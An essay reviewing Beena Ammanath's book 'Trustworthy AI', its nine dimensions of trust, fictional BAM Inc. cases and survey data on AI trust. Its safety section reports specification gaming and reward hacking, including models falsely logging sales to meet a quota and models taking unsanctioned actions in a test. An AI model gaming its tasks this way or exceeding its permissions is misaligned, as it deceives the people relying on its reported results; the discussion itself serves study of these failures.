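# Beena Ammanath's "Trustworthy AI" (2022): its claims and reception

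## The book, its author and its intended readers

*Trustworthy AI: A Business Guide for Navigating Trust and Ethics in AI* is a book for company leaders by Beena Ammanath, a computer scientist who heads the Global Deloitte AI Institute, a research centre within the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte. Wiley published it on 22 March 2022 as a 224-page hardcover. Ammanath argues that trust in artificial intelligence has several parts, and that a company has to build them into a system from its design through its daily use. Trustworthy AI, in this sense, is AI that people have good reason to rely on. Deloitte also uses the phrase as the name of a framework it announced in 2020 and of services it sells.

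The book has twelve chapters. The first is a primer on AI. The next nine cover what Ammanath calls the dimensions of trust, the qualities that can make a system worth trusting: fair and impartial, robust and reliable, transparent, explainable, secure, safe, respectful of privacy, accountable, and responsible. In scenes set at BAM Inc., a fictional manufacturer with about $4 billion in annual business, executives run into problems with these dimensions. Chapter 11 describes how a company can identify the dimensions that matter to it, then cultivate them through its people, processes and technologies, and the last chapter looks ahead.

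### Basic terms

Ammanath opens *A Primer on Modern AI*, the first chapter, by objecting to the habit of describing AI as though it thinks or has a will. Even the field's ordinary words, "training" and "learning", encourage the habit, she notes. On her account an AI tool is a very complex mathematical calculation, which people have constructed so that its result accurately describes something in the real world. The point does some work for her later. Equations "could never be punished or held to account in a meaningful way", as Ammanath put it in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, a book club, so some human being has to answer for what they do. (A reader who doubts the flat statement that AI does not think can still accept this. The argument needs only the premise that punishing a program achieves nothing.)

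Practitioners call such a calculation a model. Bowdoin College's *AI Glossary* defines machine learning as improvement at a task through data instead of explicit programming. Developers supply examples, called training data, and a procedure adjusts the model until it fits them.

Just before the book was published, Ammanath gave the example of a system that predicts when a laptop will fail, in INDIAai's *Beena Amanath on importance of trustworthiness and diversity in AI*, an interview for an Indian government website. The training data might be the records of several thousand laptops, with their age, their temperature readings and the date each broke down. Deployment is when a company puts the finished model to work, here on laptops that its staff are using. The AI lifecycle runs from the first idea through data, training, testing and deployment to monitoring and, eventually, retirement. The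 late stages matter because manufacturers bring out laptops with different parts, and a model trained on the old ones becomes less accurate, a problem that engineers call model drift.

AI governance is the set of roles, rules and checks an organisation uses to direct all this. For the laptop model, it would determine who approves the system, who monitors its error rate and who may switch it off.

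### Ammanath's career

Ammanath studied computer science in India and told INDIAai that she was in "the third batch or so" of students to take a dedicated degree in it. Her parents would have preferred engineering or medicine. Her first job was as a developer in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and she has worked with data ever since. She holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science and an MBA, according to *Learn more about the Business Leader- Technology Playmaker of the Year*, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise interview about an award she won in 2019.

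She worked almost entirely at large companies, including E*TRADE, British Telecom, Bank of America and Thomson Reuters. She was vice president of innovation and data sciences at General Electric, according to the MIT Club of Northern California's *Beena Ammanath*, and then moved to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). By 2018, when Alameda County in California honoured her for her work in technology, she was HPE's global vice president for AI, data and innovation. She had therefore spent years buying and building corporate AI before she wrote about its ethics, and in the book she writes as someone who has had to get such systems approved and running.

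She also founded Humans for AI, a nonprofit that tries to bring more women and minorities into the field. She told INDIAai that the idea came to her when she was setting up her first data science team and noticed that her first few hires were mostly men. A team that builds a healthcare product needs designers, project managers and perhaps nurses as well as data scientists, and Humans for AI aims to give such people enough basic knowledge to take part, without trying to turn everybody into a programmer. She believes that a system only one sort of person has looked at will be incomplete as well as unfair.

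Deloitte launched its AI Institute in June 2020, with Ammanath as executive director (Deloitte, 2020). She still held the post in September 2026 and also led the Deloitte AI Academy and the firm's AI Incubator, according to Deloitte's profile, *Beena Ammanath*. She has written another book since *Trustworthy AI*, titled *Zero Latency Leadership*.

### Her reasons for writing, and her readers

In the preface, Ammanath complains that debate about AI ethics focuses on headlines about bias and on speculation about general AI, meaning a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. She says it seldom covers the decisions a business has to make. She does not dismiss the headlines, and her own examples in the Next Big Idea Club summary include software that recommends harsher or milder prison sentences according to a defendant's skin colour, and a mortgage system that marks applicants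 down for their ethnic background.

Ammanath told INDIAai that ethics can mean different things for different companies, and that somebody has to leave the catchy headlines and "go down into the weeds". Fairness hardly matters for the laptop model, which uses no data about people, but it is "absolutely important" in a system that helps to diagnose patients. She considers facial recognition a serious concern in law enforcement, where an unfair system can ruin somebody's life, but acceptable for unlocking a phone or improving safety on a factory floor.

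The laptop and hospital examples support Ammanath's point well, but the factory floor example is more doubtful. If the cameras recognise some workers' faces less well than others, those workers don't get the added safety, so fairness matters there too. Sorting uses of AI by context is sensible, but somebody still has to look closely at each context, because a quick verdict from outside can be wrong. Ammanath would probably agree, since she wants each organisation to make that judgement for each use.

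Her other reason for turning to companies was the state of the law. She told INDIAai that regulation was coming but did not exist yet, so some self-regulation was necessary in the meantime. Her claim that none existed is too strong. The 2021 report *Trustworthy AI*, from her own Deloitte AI Institute, had already listed the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, among existing rules that bear on AI, and the book's chapter on privacy has a section on laws and regulations. Still, in 2022 company leaders had to make many choices about AI with little law to guide them.

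When Deloitte announced the book through PR Newswire (2022), it described the intended readers as "C-suite executives, business leaders, and board members across all industries". (The C-suite is a company's top management.) In the preface, Ammanath also addresses engineers, ethicists and users, and the short description used by booksellers lists much the same readers. In *Who would benefit from reading your book Trustworthy AI?*, an interview with Tracey Fitzpatrick of Sarder TV, she named board members, top executives and employees in the IT industry.

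Ammanath also thinks companies outside big technology should read the book. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, she argues that AI ethics concerns them too, because manufacturers, retailers, hospitals and public services already use AI and cannot wait for another industry to work out the answers. The book's example company, an invented manufacturer, fits this argument.

Of these groups, executives seem to have shaped the book most. Eight of the nine chapters on dimensions of trust have a section with "leading practices" in its title, consultants' usual term for what well-run companies do. The chapter on transparency instead has "Taking Steps into Transparency". The accountability chapter has sections on balancing accountability against innovation and on "Laws, Lawsuits, and Liability". getAbstract's *Trustworthy AI*, from a company that sells summaries of business books, credits Ammanath with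 avoiding jargon.

The same focus affects which problems Ammanath raises and how she frames them. In *Safe*, the seventh chapter, a team of data scientists is delighted with a new system that keeps a machine's output consistently high, as the engineering department had asked. A manager called Juan asks whether speed is the only goal, and whether anyone has optimised the utility function, the quantity the system tries to maximise, for anything else. His deputy cannot see why anyone would. Juan concludes that the system needs more testing because the team has neglected the people around the machine.

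AI safety researchers commonly worry that a system will pursue exactly the goal its designers wrote down, at the expense of everything they left out. Ammanath turns this worry into a question that a manager with no mathematics can ask in a meeting, which is useful to her audience. The drawback is that she sets aside speculation about far more capable systems and keeps to the kind of harm that a plant manager could find and fix.

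The way the book presents harm has a related drawback. The Max Planck Digital Library's catalogue summary of *Trustworthy AI* lists bias and discrimination alongside damage to reputation, trouble with regulators and poor results that hurt the bottom line, all of which are consequences for the company. The harm to the rejected mortgage applicant is different, because it would remain even if no regulator or newspaper ever heard of it. Ammanath's examples suggest that she cares about the applicant too, but a book that has to persuade a board will tend to give most space to harms that also affect the firm, which are only some of the harms AI can do.

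### Deloitte's framework and Deloitte's interest

Ammanath's nine dimensions clearly derive from the Trustworthy AI framework that Deloitte (2020) announced on 26 August 2020. The framework set out six dimensions for organisations to consider when they design, develop, deploy and operate AI systems: fairness and impartiality, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, security, reliability, and privacy. In its 2021 report, the Deloitte AI Institute kept the six dimensions but widened "security" to "safe and secure" and "reliability" to "robust and reliable". Ammanath splits three of the paired dimensions to make nine.

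| Deloitte's framework, 2021 wording | Chapters in Ammanath's book |
|---|---|
| Fair and impartial | Fair and Impartial |
| Robust and reliable | Robust and Reliable |
| Respectful of privacy | Privacy |
| Transparent and explainable | Transparent; Explainable |
| Safe and secure | Secure; Safe |
| Responsible and accountable | Accountable; Responsible |

When Deloitte announced the book, it listed the qualities of trustworthy AI in the framework's six groups, with the pairs still together. The book is mostly the framework with more chapters, but splitting at least one of the pairs adds something. In 2020 Deloitte treated responsibility and accountability as a single question of who answers for a system's output, whether the developer, the tester, the product manager, or a chief executive who "might have to testify before a government body". The 2021 report likewise calls for a clear chain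 of responsibility for correcting problems. Ammanath keeps that question under "accountable" and uses "responsible" for a separate one, whether the company should release the system at all. She writes in her summary that the answer is sometimes no, a possibility that neither of Deloitte's two descriptions includes.

The split between transparent and explainable is smaller but useful. Deloitte had asked that people be able to understand how a system uses their data and reaches its decisions. Ammanath separates out the simpler question of whether people know they are dealing with an AI at all, for instance when they phone a business and a machine answers.

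Deloitte sells advice on this subject. When it launched the AI Institute in June 2020, the firm said the institute would work with ethicists and others to "raise awareness and provide services" on AI ethics. In March 2021 Deloitte (2021) announced Model Insights for Trustworthy AI, an own-brand product that monitors a client's models for bias and other weaknesses. Chatterbox Labs supplied the technology, and Ammanath said in the announcement that the product would help clients "put the Trustworthy AI framework into action". The institute's report from the same year cites Chatterbox's software as an example of how to look inside an opaque model. Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI* shows that the firm was still selling "Trustworthy AI services" in Belgium in 2026, again with six dimensions and with help in complying with the EU's AI Act.

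Deloitte's commercial interest does not make the book's advice wrong. The firm works with many companies and so sees many failures, and Ammanath had run AI teams before she joined it. But the interest is a reason to look more closely at claims that suit a consultancy, especially the claim that ethics is profitable. Deloitte promised in 2020 that its framework could bring new customers, better staff retention and higher revenue. The 2021 report supports the revenue claim with forecasts that AI will create trillions of dollars in business value, and adds that companies must be able to trust a system's outputs to capture that value. But the forecasts cover AI as a whole and don't show how much of the money depends on the kind of work Deloitte sells.

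The firm's evidence of demand has a similar limit. In its own survey of companies that had adopted AI, 95% of respondents had concerns about ethical risks, and more than 56% agreed that their organisation was slowing its adoption because of emerging risks. These figures are good evidence that executives were worried, and so that a book like this had an audience, but they do not show whether a programme built on six dimensions, or nine, would make companies' systems more trustworthy.

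## The nine qualities of trustworthy AI and the fictional company BAM Inc.

Each of the nine chapters on a dimension of trust opens with a scene at BAM Inc. in which a manager discovers that an AI system has a problem or could soon have one. The scenes add concrete examples to Ammanath's short definitions, although a few scenes fit a neighbouring dimension better than their own.

### Fair, robust and reliable

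A fair and impartial system does not treat people worse because of traits such as sex or race. In *Fair and Impartial*, Vidya, the head of human resources, needs skilled workers for BAM's high-precision machines and has more applications than her team can read. She revives an old screening system that her predecessor brought in. The company has only moderately maintained it, and she runs it with little coordination with the data and AI teams. The chief of operations notices that almost all the candidates it picked are men and asks whether any women are applying.

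That is the right question, because a shortlist of men could simply reflect a pool of male applicants. Vidya would have to compare the shortlist with the pool. If women made up 300 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, for example, a shortlist of 50 should include about 15 women, and one with only two would suggest a problem with the software. Screening software that has learned from a company's past hires tends to favour people who resemble them, so a factory that used to hire men gets more men. *From low-code to vibe code*, from the business school IMD, recounts a similar case at Amazon, which scrapped an automated hiring tool that discriminated against women because its data was biased towards men.

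Ammanath treats robustness and reliability together. A robust system stays accurate when conditions or inputs change. A reliable system performs as expected, even on inputs absent from its training data. In *Robust and Reliable*, customers are returning sub-standard parts made at two plants in Vietnam. Mariam, the manager investigating the problem, checks local processes, staff, management and a dozen other possible causes before she notices that the trouble began when BAM deployed an AI system to calibrate one type of grinding machine. The German and North American plants use the same machines and AI, and their parts are fine.

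If the machines and the software are identical, the difference presumably comes from local conditions in Vietnam, perhaps the humidity or a local supplier's steel. Ammanath explains that training data stand in for the real world. Developers train a model on one dataset and test it on another, and if the results match, they expect it to work in the factory too. But if neither dataset includes anything from a plant like Mariam's, the model can pass its test and still fail there. In her Next Big Idea Club summary, Ammanath asks that a trustworthy system do its job "no matter what data it encounters", which no system can do. She is more realistic in the chapter, where she warns that real-world data are messy and perfect operating conditions are rare.

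### Transparent and explainable

Ammanath's short definition of transparency requires only that people know an AI system is there and what it is for. Explainability concerns how the system works, which she thinks people should be able to understand without a PhD.

In *Transparent*, Walter manages BAM's largest plant, in Wichita, Kansas. He tells head office he doesn't need an AI system to monitor his equipment, but they install one anyway. Some of its warnings are uncannily good. For example, it detects that a lathe motor has drifted barely outside its safe range, which could have become a real problem. Other warnings are about faults that don't exist. Walter's only information about the system is a three-page memo. When it predicts that a gear shaper, a machine for cutting gears, will fail catastrophically within hours, he ignores the warning.

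This system is transparent by the short definition, because Walter knows it is there and what it is for. He has no idea how it works, but that is a failure of explanation, so the story would fit the next chapter just as well. Ammanath describes transparency more broadly in her summary, where she writes that people should know about an AI so that they can make informed decisions, including whether to trust it and why, and Walter can't do that.

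Walter probably most needed a record of how often the warnings had been right. Suppose checking the gear shaper costs $1,000 and would prevent a breakdown costing $100,000. Checking then saves money on average if more than one warning in a hundred is correct. Walter could make this comparison without understanding the model, and he would see that a system with many false alarms may still deserve his attention.

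Francis's story in *Explainable* shows the difference between the two ideas more clearly. As chief marketing officer, he buys a system that finds potential customers and sends them targeted marketing. The vendor boasts that it can produce upwards of 20% more leads and turn 15% more of them into sales. Everyone involved knows the system is AI and what it is supposed to do. After a few weeks it has made little difference, and a few weeks later the return on investment is falling. Potential customers tell the sales team that BAM's material has nothing to do with their industry. When the team asks Francis what is going wrong, he can't explain it.

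Francis could tell from the sales figures that the system was failing, but he needs an explanation to repair it or to decide that nobody can. The customers' complaint is a clue, because it suggests that the system has learned little about the industries BAM sells to.

### Private and secure

Ammanath writes in her summary that every person and organisation has a valid expectation of privacy, and that AI must respect it. In the story in *Privacy*, BAM's products send back detailed data on how they are running, and AI systems use it to tell customers when a part needs maintenance or replacement. One country's law restricts the export of such data. As a result, Marguerite, the chief data officer, can hardly see how BAM's products are doing there, and she thinks the law makes no sense.

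These are data about machines, and the scene presents the law as an obstacle to good service. Ammanath counts organisations among those who can expect privacy, so a factory that would rather not reveal how hard it runs its equipment has a claim too. But she later says that the issue is "most visceral when it comes to data about people", and the scene includes no such data. It works better as a lesson in compliance, because it shows that a company operating in many countries can't design its data systems as though there were only one privacy law.

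A secure system is one that criminals cannot corrupt. In *Secure*, a law enforcement agency warns Masami, the chief information officer, about a new attack on AI that reviews and pays suppliers' invoices. The AI looks for fraud, but an attacker can trick it into revealing sensitive financial information. Nobody has attacked BAM yet. Masami asks her team to look for weaknesses, work out how to fix them, and consider whether BAM should use the system at all. BAM has a lot to lose because many customers chose it for how well it guards their secrets.

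### Safety, and what people permit

Ammanath calls a system safe if it does not inadvertently cause physical, financial or emotional harm. Security concerns people who try to make a system misbehave, while a safety failure can happen without an attacker. Juan's case involves no attacker, and nobody had been hurt, because his team's new system was only entering testing when he asked about goals other than speed.

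After the scene, Ammanath writes more generally in *Safe* that AI systems "can only do what designers and operators permit them to do", and that safety is therefore "a human charge". She similarly writes in the first chapter that AI "as it is today" accomplishes "only what it is designed to do". Both claims fit her view of AI as a tool.

The word "permit" is ambiguous, since a person can permit something by authorising it or merely by leaving it possible. If Ammanath means the second, her sentence is true of any machine and not very reassuring, because a system could do whatever people forgot to rule out. A busy executive is more likely to read it in the first sense, as a promise that the system will stay within what the company wants. Juan's case counts against that reading, because the system met engineering's request and still left out the people around the machine.

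Researchers have studied a more dramatic version of this problem, called reward hacking or specification gaming. A system finds a way to score well that its designers never intended, often while "optimizing the objective exactly as specified", in the words of *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The cause is sometimes a flawed scoring rule and sometimes a loophole in the system's surroundings. Juan's system is a milder case, because it has not found a trick and its goal is just too narrow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. The book recommends that developers log measures of the real task separately from the reward. For Juan, that might mean recording near misses and wear on the machine alongside its output.

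More recent systems also do things that their users have forbidden. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, which could be set in BAM's sales office, the model has to record confirmed sales from its email on the last day of the quarter, but the valid ones fall short of its quota. It can reach the quota only by cheating, for instance by logging a colleague's sale as its own or confirming one at too large a discount.

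All the leading models they tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after they learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness cut the rate substantially but not to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI does only what people authorise. In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during a test, though without causing real-world harm.

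Ammanath has a reasonable reply. She was writing in 2022 about the tools businesses then had, such as résumé screeners and invoice checkers, and she limits her claim to them with the words "as it is today". She also knew that a system's goals can differ from people's values, since her chapter on safety has a section called "Aligning Human Values and AI Objectives". Her practical conclusion holds either way. People choose the goal, the data and when to release the system, and they have to answer for the result whether or not they foresaw it.

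An example in her first chapter counts against the claim, though. In 2011, Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean gave a neural network 10 million unlabeled images, and within three days it had formed its own categories for human faces, human bodies and cat faces. They had designed it to find patterns, but nobody had told it to look for cats. So the claim was too strong even for the AI of its day, and it could lead a manager who takes it literally to check only the system's instructions, when the company also needs someone to watch what the system does.

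### Accountable

*Who Is Accountable When AI Fails?*, an extract from the book's accountability chapter published in the magazine Chief Executive, describes a purchasing failure at BAM. Akmal, the chief procurement officer, is proud of his purchasing software, which he persuaded a doubtful chief financial officer to pay for. The program takes the list of materials for a project, checks availability and cost, and recommends what to buy, from whom, and where to send it. Several months later, the chief financial officer phones to say that BAM is paying nearly 15% more per ton for raw materials on one project than it did before the new tools. Akmal protests that his team optimised for efficiency and timeliness, which surely couldn't raise costs by that much. The chief financial officer asks who is responsible, and Akmal doesn't know.

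Ammanath suggests four candidates:

- the vendor that supplied the system
- the data scientists who tuned it for BAM
- Akmal and his team, who may have optimised for the wrong things
- the chief financial officer, who approved the purchase

She then asks whether the aim is to find the most accountable person or everyone with any accountability, and says the matter "does not lend itself to a neat parsing". Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things", because many pieces of technology contribute as well. Ammanath makes a similar point, noting that a company may run an AI tool alongside hundreds of other systems.

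Her list could be longer. It omits the chief technology officer, who joined the project. The program only made recommendations, so somebody at BAM either approved the more expensive purchases or decided that they needed no approval. Finance noticed the prices months later, although it is procurement's job to know them. The scene doesn't rule out that raw materials simply became more expensive, in which case nobody would be to blame. For a real company, the most useful thing to find out might be why nobody in Akmal's office was comparing the new prices with the old ones.

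Ammanath builds her definition of accountability on the work of Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist who proposed accountability, responsibility and transparency as three separate principles for designing AI. According to Ammanath, Dignum holds that an accountable system can explain its decisions, and that accountability belongs to the whole arrangement of people, rules and technology around a tool. Ammanath's definition also requires the people who develop and use the system to be able to explain both its decisions and their own, and to understand that they are accountable.

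The last part is circular because it uses the word it is meant to define, but the intention is clear enough: people should know in advance that they will have to answer. The demand that the system explain itself is a bigger problem. Many models are too complex to explain fully, and a company could take the definition to mean that nobody can be accountable for them. The principles of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, avoid this problem. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) reproduces these principles, which hold institutions responsible for the decisions of their algorithms even where a detailed explanation isn't feasible. This rule is safer because it gives a company no reason to prefer a system it cannot explain.

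*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes Dignum as describing a need to explain and justify decisions to partners, users and others who interact with the system. Ammanath's definition names no audience, although she writes elsewhere in the extract that a business should be clear about who is accountable "for what and to whom".

Ammanath's main advice is that companies may do best to ask less about who is to blame and more about "who to call on to make things right". She worries that data scientists who fear for their careers over outcomes they couldn't predict will attempt less. People who expect punishment also tend to hide mistakes, which supports her advice. But she also suggests an advisory board with "clear penalties for bad consequences", and doesn't explain how the two fit together. One way would be to penalise people who skipped a check and spare those who made an honest error.

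The advice works well in Akmal's case because BAM lost the money and can change the software, so once somebody corrects the settings, nobody else has a complaint. It works less well for a qualified woman whom Vidya's screener rejected. Even if the right engineer quickly repairs the screener for later applicants, she still has no job and may not know that software turned her down. She needs somebody who owes her an answer, and possibly compensation or a second look at her application.

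Other writers on the subject emphasise this need. The computer scientist Michael Winikoff lists a social framework for recourse among the prerequisites for trusting autonomous systems, according to *Designing for Accountable Agents*. The Association for Computing Machinery wants organisations to record their models, data and decisions so that others can audit them when they suspect harm. Ammanath does mention restitution in the extract, and the chapter has a section on lawsuits and liability. A company could also read "make things right" as covering the injured person. But the advice as she states it is about correcting errors inside the business, and a company that followed only that part could leave the rejected applicant with nobody to turn to.

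Even the internal part has been difficult for companies. BSI, the British standards body, reported in July 2026 limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for their AI.

### Responsible

In everyday English "accountable" and "responsible" are near synonyms, and Ammanath's characters use them that way. When the chief financial officer asks Akmal who is responsible, he wants somebody to answer for the invoices. As one of Ammanath's dimensions, though, "responsible" is about whether to use a system at all. According to *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), Dignum uses "responsibility" to mean the chain that links a system's actions to the decisions of the people involved, which Ammanath would mostly call accountability.

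In *Responsible*, Elsa, the chief operations officer, wanders into the empty data science lab at lunchtime and reads a list of project ideas on the whiteboard. Most are ordinary, such as a chatbot for dealing with suppliers. The last is "customer personality assessment from internet scrape", which would collect what customers have left on search engines and social media to judge their characters. Elsa is fairly sure this does not fit BAM's values and goes to find the team.

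Nobody has built anything yet, so nobody has a decision to answer for. Even if BAM went ahead and followed everything in the accountability chapter, with a named owner who could explain each profile and correct mistakes, it would still be profiling people who never agreed to it. Accountability and privacy therefore need separate chapters. The scene is also a better privacy story than Marguerite's, because it concerns people who would probably object if they knew.

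Elsa pays too little attention to two details. The whiteboard also lists a recognition system to monitor the shop floor for safety concerns, which would presumably watch BAM's own employees, but this doesn't trouble her. She also sees the list only because she happened to walk past at lunchtime, and a company that relies on chance to catch its bad ideas will miss most of them.

### What the invented cases can and cannot do

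The stories are good at showing that a problem with AI seldom looks like one when it first reaches an executive. Mariam sees returned shipments, Francis sees disappointing sales and Akmal gets an angry phone call about invoices. Mariam investigates a dozen other causes before she thinks of the software, as most managers probably would. Reading these cases may lead someone to suspect the software a little sooner, which a list of definitions would be less likely to do.

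They also let Ammanath describe failures in more detail than a real company would usually allow, including the conversation in which the finance chief threatens the head of procurement.

But Ammanath invents what happens at BAM, which limits what readers can learn from it. Mariam can identify the AI as the likely cause because Ammanath made the machines in every country identical, whereas a real manager would have plants of different ages with different staff. The stories also can't show how common these failures are. Amazon's hiring tool is better evidence of that than Vidya's, because it at least shows that a large company made this mistake. According to getAbstract, Ammanath also uses research and real-world examples.

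The limit matters most for Ammanath's remedies. If a fictional company adopts an advisory board and its troubles end, the author has invented both the board and the result. Learning whether such measures work would require records from real companies that tried them, and preferably from similar companies that did not.

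## The argument that trust must be built in across the AI lifecycle

BAM's managers mostly find their problems late, after the parts have come back or the invoices have gone up. Ammanath's case for acting earlier rests on four premises:

1. People will not use AI that they do not trust, or it will fail.
2. Trust is therefore the right thing to aim for.
3. No single set of rules fits every use of AI.
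4. Trust takes deliberate work at every stage of a system's life.

### Whether people use AI they distrust

In the book's foreword, Kay Firth-Butterfield, who then led the World Economic Forum's work on AI, writes, "What we do not trust, we will not use." In the introduction, Ammanath calls trust the most significant factor in our future with AI and warns that it is nearly impossible to repair once broken.

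In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about their use of AI and their trust in it. KPMG, a competitor of Deloitte, partly funded the survey. Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly, though "regularly" could mean once every few months. Only 46% were willing to trust it, meaning they would rely on its output or share information with it. So at least a fifth of the respondents regularly used AI without being willing to trust it.

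People who trust AI more still tend to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a poll of 1,090 US adults, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. A single poll can't show whether trust led people to use AI or using it led them to trust it.

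Changes over time are harder to reconcile with Firth-Butterfield's sentence. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%.

More recent American surveys show rising use of AI and flat trust in it. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers-led online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, while overall confidence in AI stayed at 46%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults, found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as before.

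The correlation and the trends can both be true. Trust may affect who takes up AI first, while convenience, free access and employers bring in many of the others. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees why they never used AI at work, 58% said it was not helpful or needed for their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. Distrust may matter more among people who avoid AI altogether. A trade magazine's report, *New Poll Finds Americans Use AI but Don't Trust It* (2026), describes distrust as a leading barrier for Americans who use no AI at work or at home.

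The foreword's claim is therefore false if taken literally, but it looks true that people who distrust AI limit what they let it do. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision. BAM was nominally using the monitoring system at Walter's plant, for example, but the company did not benefit from the warning Walter ignored.

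This weaker claim is enough to interest a board, but it does little to help the women Vidya's screening software rejected, who never chose the software and can't stop using it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

According to *Trust in FinTech and AI*, a chapter of *The AI Book*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wants more trust in trustworthy things but not in untrustworthy ones. She thinks simply making people more trusting is the wrong goal. A company that loses money because of distrust might pursue that goal anyway, and a friendly chatbot voice could win trust without improving bad software.

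One of Ammanath's own examples supports O'Neill. A delivery robot has learned to recognise roads, kerbs and pedestrians, but its training data contained no railway tracks. When it encounters tracks, it classifies them with high confidence as a new kind of footpath and follows them because they are quicker. If no train comes, the robot records a successful delivery and may look for more tracks. Its operators may not know about the tracks, and they trust the robot more than they should.

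Gillespie and colleagues found something similar among employees who use AI: 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. Some of the recent fall in trust may therefore be good news. The researchers suggest that employees who encountered errors and fabricated answers went through a "healthy recalibration" of their expectations.

The book's title refers to trustworthiness, which O'Neill emphasises, but the foreword and introduction are about trust, and the two are easy to confuse. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Walter's monitor could be trustworthy without his trusting it, and if head office ordered him to obey every warning, he would act as though he trusted it even though he didn't. Knowles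 and Richards (2024), in *ACM Techbrief*, add that trustworthiness produces trust only when people perceive it.

The philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Ryan have a more basic objection, that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. When you trust a friend, you expect her to care about your interests, or at least to answer for letting you down, and a machine can do neither. *Trust in FinTech and AI* explains that O'Neill likewise attributes trustworthiness to the people and organisations that develop a technology. Ammanath concedes much of this when she says that nobody can meaningfully hold an equation to account.

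Her comparison with car brakes suggests a reply. In *Looking Forward*, the last chapter, she writes that we need the same confidence in AI that we have that our cars will stop when we press the brakes. People who say they trust their brakes mean that they have good reason to expect them to work, because engineers tested them and mechanics inspect them. They don't mean that the brakes care about the driver. Ammanath could replace "trust" with "justified reliance" and lose almost nothing from her chapters on robustness, security and safety. Her chapters on accountability and responsibility mainly concern people, and Metzinger and Ryan accept that we can trust people.

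That seems a good answer to the complaint about the word. The practical worry behind it remains, because a label such as "trustworthy AI" may encourage customers to think about the product when they should be asking about the company. Their trust already seems to depend heavily on institutions. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of their survey data, confidence in the laws on AI and in the organisations using it predicted trust far more strongly (coefficient 0.62) than expected benefits did (0.23). All the answers came from one questionnaire, so the model can't establish causation. In the United States, only 27% of people trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup (2026).

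The brakes also differ from much of the AI in the book. A driver who presses the pedal learns at once whether the brakes work, and she is at risk herself if they don't. Vidya sees only a shortlist, and a mistake harms somebody else. In *Looking Forward*, Ammanath remarks that ethics is "perhaps too narrow" a priority because we want tools that do what we expect in the way we desire. This difference makes her remark hard to accept, since a screening system that rejects women could do exactly what a prejudiced manager desires.

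### One person-detector, two uses

In her Next Big Idea Club summary, Ammanath imagines an AI tool that recognises people however they look or move. One company uses it in a self-driving car to avoid pedestrians, and another uses it in a stadium to count visits to the concession stands. Although the software is the same, it needs to be far more accurate in the car.

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses one person in every 1,000. A stadium with 20,000 visits to its stands would count 19,980, an error too small to change how many hot dogs a manager orders. The stadium only needs a count that is right on average, so if the error rate is steady, it can correct for it by adding 0.1% to the total. A car that meets 20,000 pedestrians would miss 20 of them, and adjusting the total would not help those 20, because the car has to detect each person.

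Ammanath concludes that no single set of rules can cover every scenario. If she means a single accuracy threshold, she is plainly right. But a common rule can take account of how a system is used. Both companies could follow the rule "Test the system where you will use it, and allow fewer errors where an error does more harm", and the carmaker would have to meet a much stricter standard.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the European Union adopted it in 2024. Broadly, the Act bans a few practices, places strict requirements on uses it classes as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants, and places few on most others. It would set very different requirements for Vidya's software and a stadium counter.

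Some rules may not need grading, because most Americans want the same rule in quite different settings. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% wanted companies to disclose when it makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these.

Ammanath softens the claim in the book. In the eleventh chapter, *Trustworthy AI in Practice*, she writes that there are "universal approaches and principles" and that a company should combine its practices into one consistent regime for all its AI. That is more sensible than the summary's version, which could let any company exempt itself from rules it finds inconvenient.

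### The work at each stage

The last premise is the strongest, and it depends little on the others. Mariam's customers would return bad parts whether or not anyone trusted the software that calibrated the grinding machines.

In an extract from the chapter on reliability, Ammanath suggests checking a model's robustness by comparing its error rates in training, testing and operation, which should be nearly the same. She adds that all models are brittle to some degree, so a company has to find out where its own model breaks.

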